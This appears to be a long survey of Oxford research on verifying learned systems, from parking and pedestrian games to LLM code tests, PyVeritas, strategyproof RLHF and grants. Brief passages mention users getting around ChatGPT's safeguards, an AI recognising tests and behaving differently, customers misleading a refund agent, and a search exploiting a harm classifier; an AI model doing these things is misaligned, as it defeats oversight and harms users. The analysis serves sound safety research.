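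*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore et al., 2019) studies end-to-end control, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The networks are Bayesian and drive in a simulator. For each input, the method computes how uncertain the network is, fast enough to use while driving. It also estimates the probability that the car stays safe for a fixed time in a given scenario, which is closer to measuring crashes than tests on single inputs are. The paper compares three ways of approximating the posterior and concludes that the uncertainty measures could help a car avoid collisions.

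By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent simulated runs are enough to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Even if all 738 runs were safe, the failure probability could still be 0.4%, and the result would apply only to that scenario in that simulator.

### Agents that observe the world through a network

In a neuro-symbolic model, a network handles perception and ordinary rules handle decisions. The world has continuous states, such as the positions of two cars. The network turns each state into one of finitely many symbols, called percepts, such as "in square (2, 3)". Each agent also has a small memory with finitely many values and picks its next action from a finite list.

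Kwiatkowska's group divides the state space along the boundaries between a neural network's percepts. A regular grid would give a finite model, but its lines rarely match these boundaries. For a ReLU network, the preimage of each percept consists of finitely many polyhedra. Together these polyhedra cover the state space, and all states in one polyhedron look the same to the agent.

### The parking game

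In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with two cars on a 4-by-4 square that has two parking spots. Both cars choose at the same time whether to move up, down, left or right by 0.5, and a car that perceives itself at a parking spot can also park. If both cars are heading for the red car's target spot and the blue car appears to be closer, the red car picks one of the two spots at random as its new target.

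The percept for each car is one of 16 squares, and the rewards depend on the percepts. At each step the red car receives:

- 1,000 if it is in its target's square and the blue car is elsewhere
- 500 if both cars are in that square
- −1,000 if both cars are in the same square anywhere else
- 0 in all other cases

The red car maximises its total reward, with a discount factor of 0.6 per step, and the blue car minimises it. The computation then runs as follows:

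1. Divide the state space into regions with the same percepts and rewards, and give each region the value 0.
2. For every region and every pair of actions, work out where the states in the region end up. If they end up in different regions, split the region accordingly.
3. Take one state from each piece and solve the table of payoffs for the two cars' actions, as PRISM-games does for a finite game. The result is the new value of the whole piece.
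4. Repeat the last two steps until the values change by less than 10⁻⁶.

One state per piece is enough because all states in a piece receive the same reward and lead to regions with the same values. The stopping rule is safer here than in the PRISM examples without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.6, if the last iteration changes the values by at most d, the remaining error is at most 1.5d, as long as the program measures the change over all regions.

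Along one axis, the boundaries between squares are at 1, 2 and 3. A car between 0 and 1 that moves right by 0.5 stays in its square if it starts below 0.5 and otherwise enters the next one, so the algorithm cuts the square at 0.5. Moves then always take boundaries to boundaries, so no more cuts are necessary and each axis has 8 pieces. Two cars with two coordinates each give 8⁴ = 4,096 regions for each target spot, which matches the result Yan and colleagues report. Their program needed 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds.

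The method is sensitive to such details. If the cars moved by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cuts would fall at every multiple of 0.1, and each target would have 2.56 million regions, 625 times as many.

The 3,825-second run used perception with straight grid lines, not a neural network. Yan and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 10 hidden units for this task and computed its regions, but they give no solution time for it. They assume that both cars know the full state when they choose their actions, so perception affects the game's rewards and options but doesn't hide anything from the players.

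Some of the resulting moves look strange. In one area where the red car can't avoid a crash on the way to its spot, it delays the crash, because a penalty of 1,000 counts as only 600 one step later. Elsewhere it drives in a direction that makes it eligible for a new random target.

### When the car doesn't know where it is

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the car knows the full state. The model now has only one car, which knows its percepts but not its coordinates. The car keeps a belief, a probability distribution over its possible positions, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every move and percept.

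The reward is 1,000 for each step in which the car perceives itself at the spot, and the discount factor is 0.8. A car that is already there can collect 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000, and each move of delay multiplies this by 0.8. Suppose the car knows that the spot is one move away, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that its next percept will show which. If it moves right and the spot is there, it collects 4,000. If the spot is on the left, it needs three moves in total and collects 2,560. Moving right therefore yields 3,280 on average, as does moving left.

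The algorithm, NS-HSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value for every belief. Each plan it has found gives a lower bound, such as the 3,280. Extra information never lowers the best value, and a car that knew its side would collect 4,000, so 4,000 is an upper bound for a car that doesn't. Looking one move ahead from the uncertain belief lowers the upper bound to 3,280 as well. NS-HSVI repeatedly simulates a run, steers toward the beliefs where the bounds are furthest apart, and updates the bounds there. It stops when the bounds for the starting belief are close enough.

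A plan's value is constant on each polyhedron, so the program can store it as a list of polyhedra with numbers attached. The lists get long:

| Task | Hidden units | Starting belief | Polyhedra stored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4×4, one obstacle | 14 | 5 points | 47,719 | 42 s |
| Parking, 4×4, one obstacle | 14 | 1 region | 35,751 | 80 s |
| Parking, 8×8, four obstacles | 15 | 3 points | 1,410,799 | 1,820 s |
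| Parking, 8×8, four obstacles | 15 | 1 region | 550,685 | 2,075 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks of 16 | 4 points | 32,387 | 184 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks of 16 | 1 region | 21,102 | 2,419 s |

The network for the small car park has 62 polygons for 16 percepts, and any further splitting comes from the dynamics. The computed values agree with a calculation by hand. The value for the starting region in the 4×4 car park is between 2,047.999 and 2,048, which matches 5,000 × 0.8⁴ = 2,048 and means the car parks after four moves. The value for the 8×8 car park corresponds to twelve moves.

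A real car will never be exactly at one of the points in a point-based belief, but a region-based belief covers every position inside its regions. When Yan and colleagues shifted the starting points slightly, the region-based values were always at least as high as the point-based ones. They also compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a solver for finite POMDPs. SARSOP was faster, but it worked on a list of states that the researchers had computed in advance. For small shifts, its guaranteed values were no better than those of NS-HSVI and often worse.

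These bounds are on the total reward, not on the probability of a crash. Suppose the car could be at any of three places, and a shortcut saves one move from each but runs through an obstacle from one of them. Saving a move adds 2,560 − 2,048 = 512 to the reward. With a penalty of 1,000, a collision on the next move lowers the reward by 800, or by 267 on average over the three places, so the optimal strategy takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 5,000, the average loss is 1,333 and the car goes around. Yan and colleagues likewise found that their optimal strategy could hit the obstacle with a penalty of 1,000, but that every path avoided it with a penalty of 5,000. An engineer therefore has to check separately that the finished strategy avoids the obstacles.

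In the aircraft task, a pilot receives advice from networks that take the difference in altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet. The strategies steered the aircraft out of the collision zone from every starting point shown, sometimes narrowly. In the cases Yan and colleagues measured, the strategies followed the networks' advice at most a third of the time. They say this is because many strategies are equally good and few of the 15 possible actions count as following the advice. The accuracy of these runs is unclear, because the stated target was a gap of at most 0.1 between the bounds but seven of the eight reported gaps are larger. The largest gap, 1.24, is still small compared with the penalty of 1,000 for a near collision.

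The method also limits how vehicles can move. Yan and colleagues couldn't use a related system that advises pilots to turn, because turning bends polyhedra into shapes with curved sides. Steering a car causes the same problem. The car in the model instead slides up, down, left or right by a fixed distance.

### A pedestrian who may step out

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) adds an opponent, a pedestrian at the roadside who may step out or turn back as a car approaches a crossing. The car observes the pedestrian only through a network that rates them as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car chooses how hard to brake or accelerate based on this rating and its own speed.

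The researchers trained the network on PIE, a public dataset of street videos labeled with what pedestrians intend to do. The network doesn't process the video itself. It takes four numbers that give the pedestrian's position relative to the car at two successive moments, so something else must first find the pedestrian in the image. The preimages show that the network mostly rates crossing as unlikely when the pedestrian stands still or moves away from the road.

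In games with hidden information, each player normally has to reason about what the other believes, what the other believes about those beliefs, and so on. The researchers avoid this by letting the pedestrian know everything, including the car's speed and percepts. The pedestrian can then work out the car's belief, and the car needs a belief only about the pedestrian's position. The analysis is also a worst case, because this fully informed pedestrian tries to cause a collision. Any guarantee therefore holds for every pedestrian with the same possible moves and requires no data on how people usually behave.

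The solution method extends NS-HSVI. At each belief, it solves a small game between the players by linear programming instead of picking the car's best action. Yan and colleagues simulated the car's strategies against a pedestrian crossing from right to left. They found safe strategies in many cases, including one where the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early enough for the car to react. In another case, the network recognised the intention much later, and they could not find a strategy that was always safe.

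They also tested a game in which a pursuer chases an evader through a 3-by-3 grid and knows its own position only through a network. With a less precise network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its own square and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited this, and the pursuer did considerably worse. In a follow-up paper, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute the strategies while the game is running and guarantee a result within a chosen margin ε of the best possible one.

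### Planning among many pedestrians

Worst-case games with one pedestrian are already hard to solve, so they are impractical for crowds. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), Sheng, Yu and colleagues, including Parker and Kwiatkowska, instead predict where people will go and measure how wrong the predictions tend to be. The pedestrians' positions are known at each moment, but the robot's own position is uncertain.

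An LSTM predicts each pedestrian's next positions. Adaptive conformal prediction then draws a circle around each prediction, with a radius C based on the last K prediction errors. In Sheng and colleagues' example, K is 30 and the allowed failure rate δ is 0.05. The radius is the ⌈31 × (1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the 30 errors, where λ starts near δ. With λ = 0.0495, that is the 30th, which is the largest error in the list, 0.736. After each step, the program adjusts λ:

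λ ← λ + α · (δ − miss), where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise.

A miss lowers λ and so tends to widen the next circle, while a hit raises λ slightly.

The planner turns the circles into a safety shield. With a required distance of 2 and a radius of 0.736, the robot must stay 2.736 away from the predicted position at the next step. Two steps ahead, the radius grows to 1.329 and the robot must stay 3.329 away. The robot chooses its actions by simulating many random futures, and the shield removes any action that could break these limits within the prediction horizon. An action is allowed only if it is safe from every position where the robot might be, however unlikely.

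The formal requirement is that the expected long-run average probability of keeping the distance is at least 1 − δ:

E[ lim (1/T) Σₜ P(distance kept at step t) ] ≥ 1 − δ

This requirement is weaker than a 95% chance of a safe trip. A robot meets it by coming too close on one in every 20 steps of each trip, or by being too close throughout 5% of its trips and never on the others. Coming too close doesn't necessarily mean colliding, though, since the required distance can include a generous buffer.

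The 5% limit on misses holds only in the long run. In the example, α is 0.0008, so a single miss lowers λ by only 0.00076. It would take 23 misses in a row before the formula required a 31st error, which doesn't exist, and the planner had to treat the circle as unlimited. Adding up the updates to λ shows that the misses can exceed 5% of the steps by at most about 22. This excess is negligible over 10,000 steps, but it allows 27 misses in the first 100. With a larger α, the radius would adjust faster but be less stable.

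The guarantee also requires that the robot always have an action that avoids the circles, and in a dense crowd it may not. It assumes that the pedestrians' paths come from a fixed, unknown distribution, so in the formal model people don't react to the robot. The definition also pools the errors of all pedestrians into one distance. If 100 predictions are each off by 0.3, the pooled error is 3, and the robot would have to keep that extra margin from everyone. Sheng and colleagues tested the planner on recorded paths of real pedestrians, with up to hundreds of people, and report that it maintained the required safety level.

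### What the research programmes have put on the road

The European Research Council's FUN2MODEL grant funded the two partially observable models from 2023. It also funded the pedestrian planner, together with the US National Science Foundation. A programme grant on mobile autonomy from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) supported some of the group's earlier work on image classifiers. The experiments in this section used simulators, recorded data or small mathematical models, and none involved a physical car.

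The largest gap between these models and a real car is the input to the network. The parking network takes two numbers and the pedestrian network four, whereas even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072. A camera also makes the modelling harder, because the planner would need a function that gives the image for every possible state of the world. This function could be a network trained to generate images from a few numbers, like the generators in VNN-COMP. Joined to the classifier, it would form a single network that maps, say, five numbers to a percept, so its preimages would have only five dimensions. The proof would then cover only generated images, which might not resemble real images of a pedestrian in an unusual coat or low sun on a wet road.

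The parking models also fix the exact positions of the spots and obstacles, so moving one obstacle means solving the model again, which took more than 20 minutes for the 8×8 car park. As with the robot that mistakes a poster for its target, the rewards depend on percepts, so a high value doesn't prove that the car has parked.

Faster preimage computation would help with part of this. Yan and colleagues list approximate preimages among their next steps, and PREMAP2 already computes them for convolutional networks. However, an approximation leaves some states near the boundaries without a definite percept, so the planner would have to allow for every possible percept there. Approximation also would not reduce the splitting caused by the car's movements, which turned the 62 polygons of the small parking network into tens of thousands.

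## Large language models and AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program around the network picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An AI agent is an LLM that can also act, for example by running code or sending emails.

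### Why the earlier proofs stop

The most obvious obstacle is size. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and the one Kwiatkowska's group certified, which reads text in photographs, had about 700,000. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024 that the group uses in experiments described below, has 32 billion. That is about 420,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the competition, and 230 times as many as the largest network of any kind there.

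LLMs also consist largely of attention layers, which are harder to bound than ReLU layers. Attention multiplies together two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Tracking a separate range for each quantity again loses the link between them. If q lies between −1 and 1, q × q lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the tracked ranges gives −1 to 1. Softmax then acts on these loose ranges, and the next layer starts from the result.

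An LLM that generates text token by token forms a feedback loop like that of a controller. If it samples its tokens, it is a Markov chain whose states are texts, so PRISM could analyse it in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 8,000 tokens, the chain has about 10³⁷⁵⁹² states, while PRISM's Bluetooth models had a little over 10¹⁰.

A proof also needs a defined region of inputs, which is hard to specify for language models. Users can type text of any length, and the work on certified text classifiers found no measure of distance between texts that reliably tracks meaning.

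Even a perfect verifier would need a definition of a bad answer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the world outside the chatbot, so the definition needs a detailed model of that world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

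### Testing models on equivalent programs

Two programs are equivalent if they always return the same output for the same input, so code avoids the difficulty of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this equivalence to test whether models follow what a program does or react to how it looks. The test results don't prove anything about untested inputs.

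A model receives a Python function and an input, predicts the output, and explains its reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, the researchers say so and ask again, for up to five rounds with the models that allow it. They then repeat the task with rewritten versions of the function. There are five kinds of rewriting:

- renaming a variable
- mirroring a comparison, so that "n % 2 == 0" becomes "0 == n % 2"
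- swapping the two branches of an if-else statement and negating the condition
- turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop
- unrolling a loop, which moves its last one or two rounds to after the loop

In one example, SemCoder, a model trained for code, correctly predicted the output of a short function with a variable called "arr". It failed when the researchers renamed the variable "eAJMfVcq".

The study covers nine models, 479 contest programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 800 short functions from CruxEval. These are the results for six of the models on LiveCodeBench:

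| Model | Correct on original | Renamed variable | Converted loop | Unrolled loop | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 38.6% | 46.8% | 34.4% | 9.4% | 55.1% |
| SemCoder (7 billion) | 48.0% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 62.6% | 76.6% | 49.1% | 18.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) | 50.5% | 54.7% | 37.8% | 15.4% | 3.0% |
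| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 72.4% | 29.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 68.1% | 55.3% | 29.6% | 0.2% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with scores dropping by up to 70 percentage points. Most of the drop for unrolled loops is probably an artefact of counting, because all nine models keep between 24% and 33% of their original score although their abilities differ widely. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest were counted as failures.

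Earlier figures support this reading. In slides from May 2025, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported that Qwen2.5-Coder scored 60% on unrolled programs, only 2 points below its score on the originals. Thirty per cent of 60% is 18%, close to the 18.4% in the later table. For the other five models in the slides, the same calculation comes within about 1.5 points of the later figures.

The gains from renaming may also be an artefact. The researchers made up to two variants of each program, and the later tables count distinct programs, so a model may have had two chances at each. In the slides, renaming did not change Qwen2.5-Coder's score.

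Some of the fragility remains after this correction. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the programs in renamed form, so at least 98.5% of them had a renamed version. Gemini 3 solved every original program but only 68.1% in renamed form. Unless time limits or other technical failures played a part, renaming made Gemini 3 fail on almost a third of the programs it had solved.

For the table's last column, three experts labelled each explanation that led to a correct answer, without knowing which model wrote it. Two of the printed examples cast doubt on the labels for answers that became correct only after feedback. GraniteCode had to say whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". It first answered yes and, when told this was wrong, switched to no, the only answer left. Its new explanation gave the words' initials as "an" instead of "aa". Llama 3.2 reached the correct total of 7 by adding two points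 and four points. The paper presents both explanations as sound reasoning.

The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 should also be read with caution because the models may have seen the programs in training, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska acknowledge. Both models came out in late 2025, and LiveCodeBench dates from 2024. On the original CruxEval functions, GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% and Gemini 3 scored 76.8%.

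### PyVeritas: proofs about a translation

Instead of verifying the model, one can verify what it writes. C has mature verification tools and Python does not. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *PyVeritas*, therefore have an LLM translate Python into C and then check the C program. The check yields a proof, but the step from Python to C does not:

1. The user supplies a Python program, a description in English, and assertions that the program must satisfy.
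2. An LLM translates the program into C.
3. PyVeritas runs both programs on the assertions. If the C version fails where the Python version passes, or does not compile, the LLM tries again.
4. CBMC, a bounded model checker, searches all runs of the C program up to a fixed length for a violated assertion.
5. If CBMC finds a violation, another tool looks for the smallest set of C statements that could be responsible, and the LLM matches them to lines of the Python program.

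One example is a function that counts the ways to share sweets among three children. The researchers added a faulty line that starts the count at 1. CBMC showed that the C version violates the assertion that there are 3 ways to share 5 sweets with a limit of 2 per child, and the tools traced the error to the added line. Cython, a conventional translator, turned the same nine lines of Python into more than 6,100 lines of C.

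Running the Python program is enough to check an assertion about one fixed input, as here. Model checking adds more when the input stays open, as in "for every number of sweets up to 100, the count is never negative". The translation to C then matters more too, because Python's integers can grow without limit, whereas an ordinary C integer usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A factorial program translated with such integers looks faithful but gives the wrong answer for 13.

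The table shows results on LiveCodeBench. The first column of figures gives the share of correct programs that CBMC verified and whose translation human experts judged equivalent. For the other columns, the researchers put one bug into each program, either a wrong comparison or a duplicated assignment with a constant added:

| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong comparison: bug found | Wrong comparison: bug vanished in translation | Duplicated assignment: bug found | Duplicated assignment: bug vanished |
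|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 83.7% | 16.9% | 62.6% | 7.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16 billion) | 65.1% | 16.1% | 42.9% | 6.7% | 69.5% |
| GraniteCode (8 billion) | 55.9% | 41.6% | 15.2% | 39.5% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 43.0% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 18.6% | 34.3% |

The model that translates correct programs best is also the most likely to repair a faulty one. This is dangerous for verification, because a proof about the repaired C program does not show that the Python program that will run is correct. Removing the English description made repairs less frequent but did not stop them.

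PyVeritas already runs both the Python program and its translation, so it could catch these cases by also rejecting any translation that passes an assertion the Python program fails. This check would cover only the inputs that were run. The translation could still remove an error at an untested input, and PyVeritas would then report the faulty program as verified.

*PastaLean* (2026) avoids the problem by using fixed rules instead of an LLM to translate Python into Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Developers or models write the requirements in Python next to the code, and the same rules translate them into a theorem. However, the rules handle only part of Python.

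### Feedback from people with their own agendas

Developers often train LLMs on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to their choices and train the model to maximise it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people misreport their preferences to steer the result. Their proofs concern incentives under stated assumptions, not what a trained model will write.

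Each of k people has a reward function r and prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward across all k people. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by answering according to a false reward function, whatever the others do.

Two existing methods are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. By pretending to care about something that nobody cares about, that person gains influence over the rest.

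With k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof reduces the problem to an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options, and either can be very bad for the group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by adding an assumption and accepting approximate strategyproofness. They estimate each person's reward, take the median instead of the average, and choose the policy with the best worst case given the estimation error. Suppose three people value formal answers at 0.2, 0.3 and −0.4. The average is 0.03, so maximizing it makes answers as formal as possible. If the third person reports −0.8 instead, the average drops to −0.1 and answers become as informal as possible, which is what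 that person wants. The median is 0.2 in both cases.

The median can also favour a policy that leaves the group worse off. With honest values of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, it favours formality although the group as a whole would be better off without it. The theorem bounds the loss. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of √(d/k) + κ·k·√(d/n), where k is the number of people, d is the number of features that describe an answer, n is the number of comparisons per person, and κ depends on how well those comparisons cover the best policy. Going from 10 people to 100 cuts the first term by a factor of about three, but makes the second ten times as large unless each person makes 100 times as many comparisons.

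The assumptions are strong for an LLM. Rewards must be linear in known features, and the policy must be able to set each feature independently of the others. For example, if two of the features are length and detail, the model must be able to write long answers without detail. The group must also represent the population whose preferences matter.

### Verifying the system around the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes leaving the model's inner workings alone and proving something about the effects of what it does. Abate is one of its 17 authors, and Joar Skalse, who shares first authorship with Dalrymple, was also at Oxford. The proposal has three parts:

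- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't support high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later inputs resembling the tested ones, an assumption that fails if a system can recognise a test and behave differently.

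The three parts closely match the Oxford methods, in which an MDP serves as the world model, a temporal logic formula as the specification, and PRISM as the verifier. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, funds the project in which Parker and Yoshida apply PRISM to business processes.

Suppose an LLM agent that handles refund requests proposes a wrong refund 5% of the time in trials, and a separate checker stops 90% of those. Each request then has a 0.5% chance of ending in a wrong refund, and the chance of at least one wrong refund in 200 requests is 63%. The calculation doesn't use the LLM's internals, so the number of parameters doesn't matter.

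The 5% figure, however, applies to ordinary customers. A dishonest customer can write messages designed to mislead the agent, and no trial gives the probability that this will work. In the cautious model, the customer can make the agent propose anything. If the checker still stops 90% of wrong refunds, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 65%. The 90% figure may not hold under attack either.

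A fixed rule in the payment program does better. If the program refuses any refund above the recorded price, no refund can exceed that price, whatever the LLM writes. The proof covers only a short piece of ordinary code. But the agent can still refund a customer who doesn't deserve a refund, because the rule limits only the amount.

### Whether an adequate world model exists

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, with no world model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a probabilistic model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. The refund rule is close to level 5 only because its requirement concerns nothing outside the payment program.

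One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula also needs a value for ε, and past data can't provide one for situations that have never occurred.

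Another reply is that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that some accurate model exists, perhaps inside the AI system itself, and humans may not be able to audit it. A proof of safety also has to cover every path, whereas a harmful plan has to work along only one.

Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it doesn't show that a proof is more trustworthy than a test, because a trial in a real office includes conditions that no engineer thought to model.

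Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't determine. Human behaviour is harder still to model, and they concede that an accurate model of it would amount to a general AI. They suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, as in the pedestrian game. This works if the set is small, as it is for someone who can only step out or turn back. But if the set contains everything a person might do after reading an email, almost no email is provably safe. An engineer then has to exclude some reactions, which again requires evidence about how people behave.

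### Harms that resist definition

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the specification also gets harder to write as a system's task becomes more open-ended, and they recommend substitutes that are easier to state. The specification for a system that designs medicines could limit how dangerous a molecule may be, and the one for a system that writes software could require that the code does what was intended and has no security holes. A general assistant needs a broad definition of harm, which these substitutes don't provide even when combined.

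They also suggest specifications written in logic whose basic terms come from neural networks. A formula could require that a system never cause harm, with a trained classifier determining what counts as harm. Such a specification is easy to write, but an AI system that searches for actions satisfying it may exploit the classifier's mistakes, like the robot that earns its reward in front of a poster, and the proof would still be valid. Ruling this out would require verifying the classifier over every situation the system could bring about, and the classifier would have to recognize far more than street signs.

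## Funding, collaborations and former members

ARIA's programme now funds projects led by Abate, Parker and Radu Calinescu, who once worked in Kwiatkowska's group. The groups come from different fields. Before ARIA, EU and British research councils funded most of the work.

### Two lines of work

PRISM grew out of doctoral research. Between 1994 and 1997 Norman wrote his thesis under Kwiatkowska on the mathematics of random processes that react to their surroundings. Parker finished his in 2002, on implementing symbolic model checking, whose compressed storage later made the Bluetooth analysis possible. The British Computer Society shortlisted Parker's thesis for its 2003 dissertation award. According to the University of Oxford, Norman worked in Kwiatkowska's group again from 2007 to 2010 and Parker from 2010 to 2015. In 2011 and 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a researcher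 on PRISMATIC, a project to build a unified tool for probabilistic verification.

Abate's research in this area dates back to a 2006 paper on stochastic hybrid systems, published at the HSCC conference. A hybrid system combines continuous quantities with discrete modes, such as a room's temperature and a heater that is either on or off. If the temperature also fluctuates at random, one can ask how likely a controller is to keep it within a safe range. HSCC gave the paper a "Test of Time" award in 2024, according to OXCAV. The engineering institute IEEE named Abate a 2024 Fellow for his work on stochastic hybrid systems.

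PRISM computes the probability of reaching or avoiding a set of states in finite models, and Abate's work does the same for continuous ones. Badings and colleagues combined the two approaches when they converted a drone's continuous motion into an interval MDP and used PRISM to analyse it.

### The grants

The table covers the larger grants behind this work and two ARIA projects by close collaborators. ERC stands for the European Research Council.

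| Grant | Funder | Dates | Amount | Led by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIWARE | ERC | May 2010 – April 2016 | €2,060,360 | Kwiatkowska | Verifying software embedded in everyday devices |
| FUN2MODEL (no. 834115) | ERC | October 2019 – September 2025 | €2,417,891 | Kwiatkowska | Guarantees for decisions based on machine learning |
| FAIR | EPSRC, businesses and universities | December 2021 – November 2026 | – | Alan Turing Institute and HSBC | Trustworthy AI in financial services |
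| ELSA | EU, Britain, Switzerland | September 2022 – August 2026 | about €10 million, shared by 26 institutions | Mario Fritz, CISPA | A European network on secure and safe AI |
| SAINT | ARIA | Active | – | Abate | Formal certification of AI agents |
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | ARIA | Active | – | Giacobbe, University of Birmingham | Proof certificates for requirements over time |
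| Business Process AI | ARIA | Announced April 2025 | – | Yoshida and Parker | Guarantees for AI that runs business processes |

The dates for VERIWARE come from the University of Oxford's *VERIWARE*, and the amount comes from CORDIS's *From Software Verification to Everyware Verification*. For FUN2MODEL, the Spanish news site Casadomo (2022) gives the same total as *FUN2MODEL*, a copy of the European Commission's data sheet published by Opendata, web and dolomites. The university announced a five-year grant in *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced Grant*, but Casadomo's dates cover six years. The Covid-19 pandemic struck five months after the project started, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which does not connect it to the extra year.

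Kwiatkowska is a member of the FAIR team, not its leader. The University of Oxford's *New Prosperity Partnership to drive responsible AI adoption across UK financial sector* describes FAIR as one of eight business-led partnerships, with Microsoft and Accenture among the affiliates. Oxford's pages on FAIR don't state the amount of funding. Proofs are only a small part of the project. The University of Oxford's *FAIR* lists validation and certification methods alongside privacy, synthetic data and regulation. Oxford expects these aims to conflict. For example, testing an algorithm for fairness may require collecting more sensitive personal data.

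Oxford's share of ELSA's funding is also hard to determine. The EU granted €7,434,059, according to Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, and Britain and Switzerland added about €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). Research.fi lists €415,000 for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory but no EU money for Oxford because, according to CORDIS, Oxford is one of seven partners that contribute without signing the grant agreement. A British guarantee scheme covers its part. ELSA was due to end in August 2025, as the University of Oxford's *ELSA* still states, but the Commission extended it by 12 months, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence*. By April 2026 the network had produced more than 200 open-access publications,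 according to Angelov's *ELSA* (2026).

ARIA publishes a total of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme but no amounts for individual projects. It lists 22 theory projects in the programme, including Abate's, Giacobbe's and one led by Calinescu, who is now at York.

Two of the nine British teams that ARIA funded in April 2025 were at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford. Yoshida and Parker lead one. Thomas Morstyn of the Department of Engineering Science leads the other, SAGEflex, which coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Neither Kwiatkowska nor Abate leads either project. ARIA has also reorganised the programme, cancelling a planned £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would have developed the machine learning and moving the part that funded the nine teams into a new area for applications.

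### What the sequence of grants shows

VERIWARE's description includes machine learning only as a technique that might help verification keep up with running software. FUN2MODEL aims to verify machine learning itself, and SAINT studies AI agents. VERIWARE supported doctoral theses on medical devices and DNA nanotechnology, while nearly all the theses from the FUN2MODEL years concern learned models.

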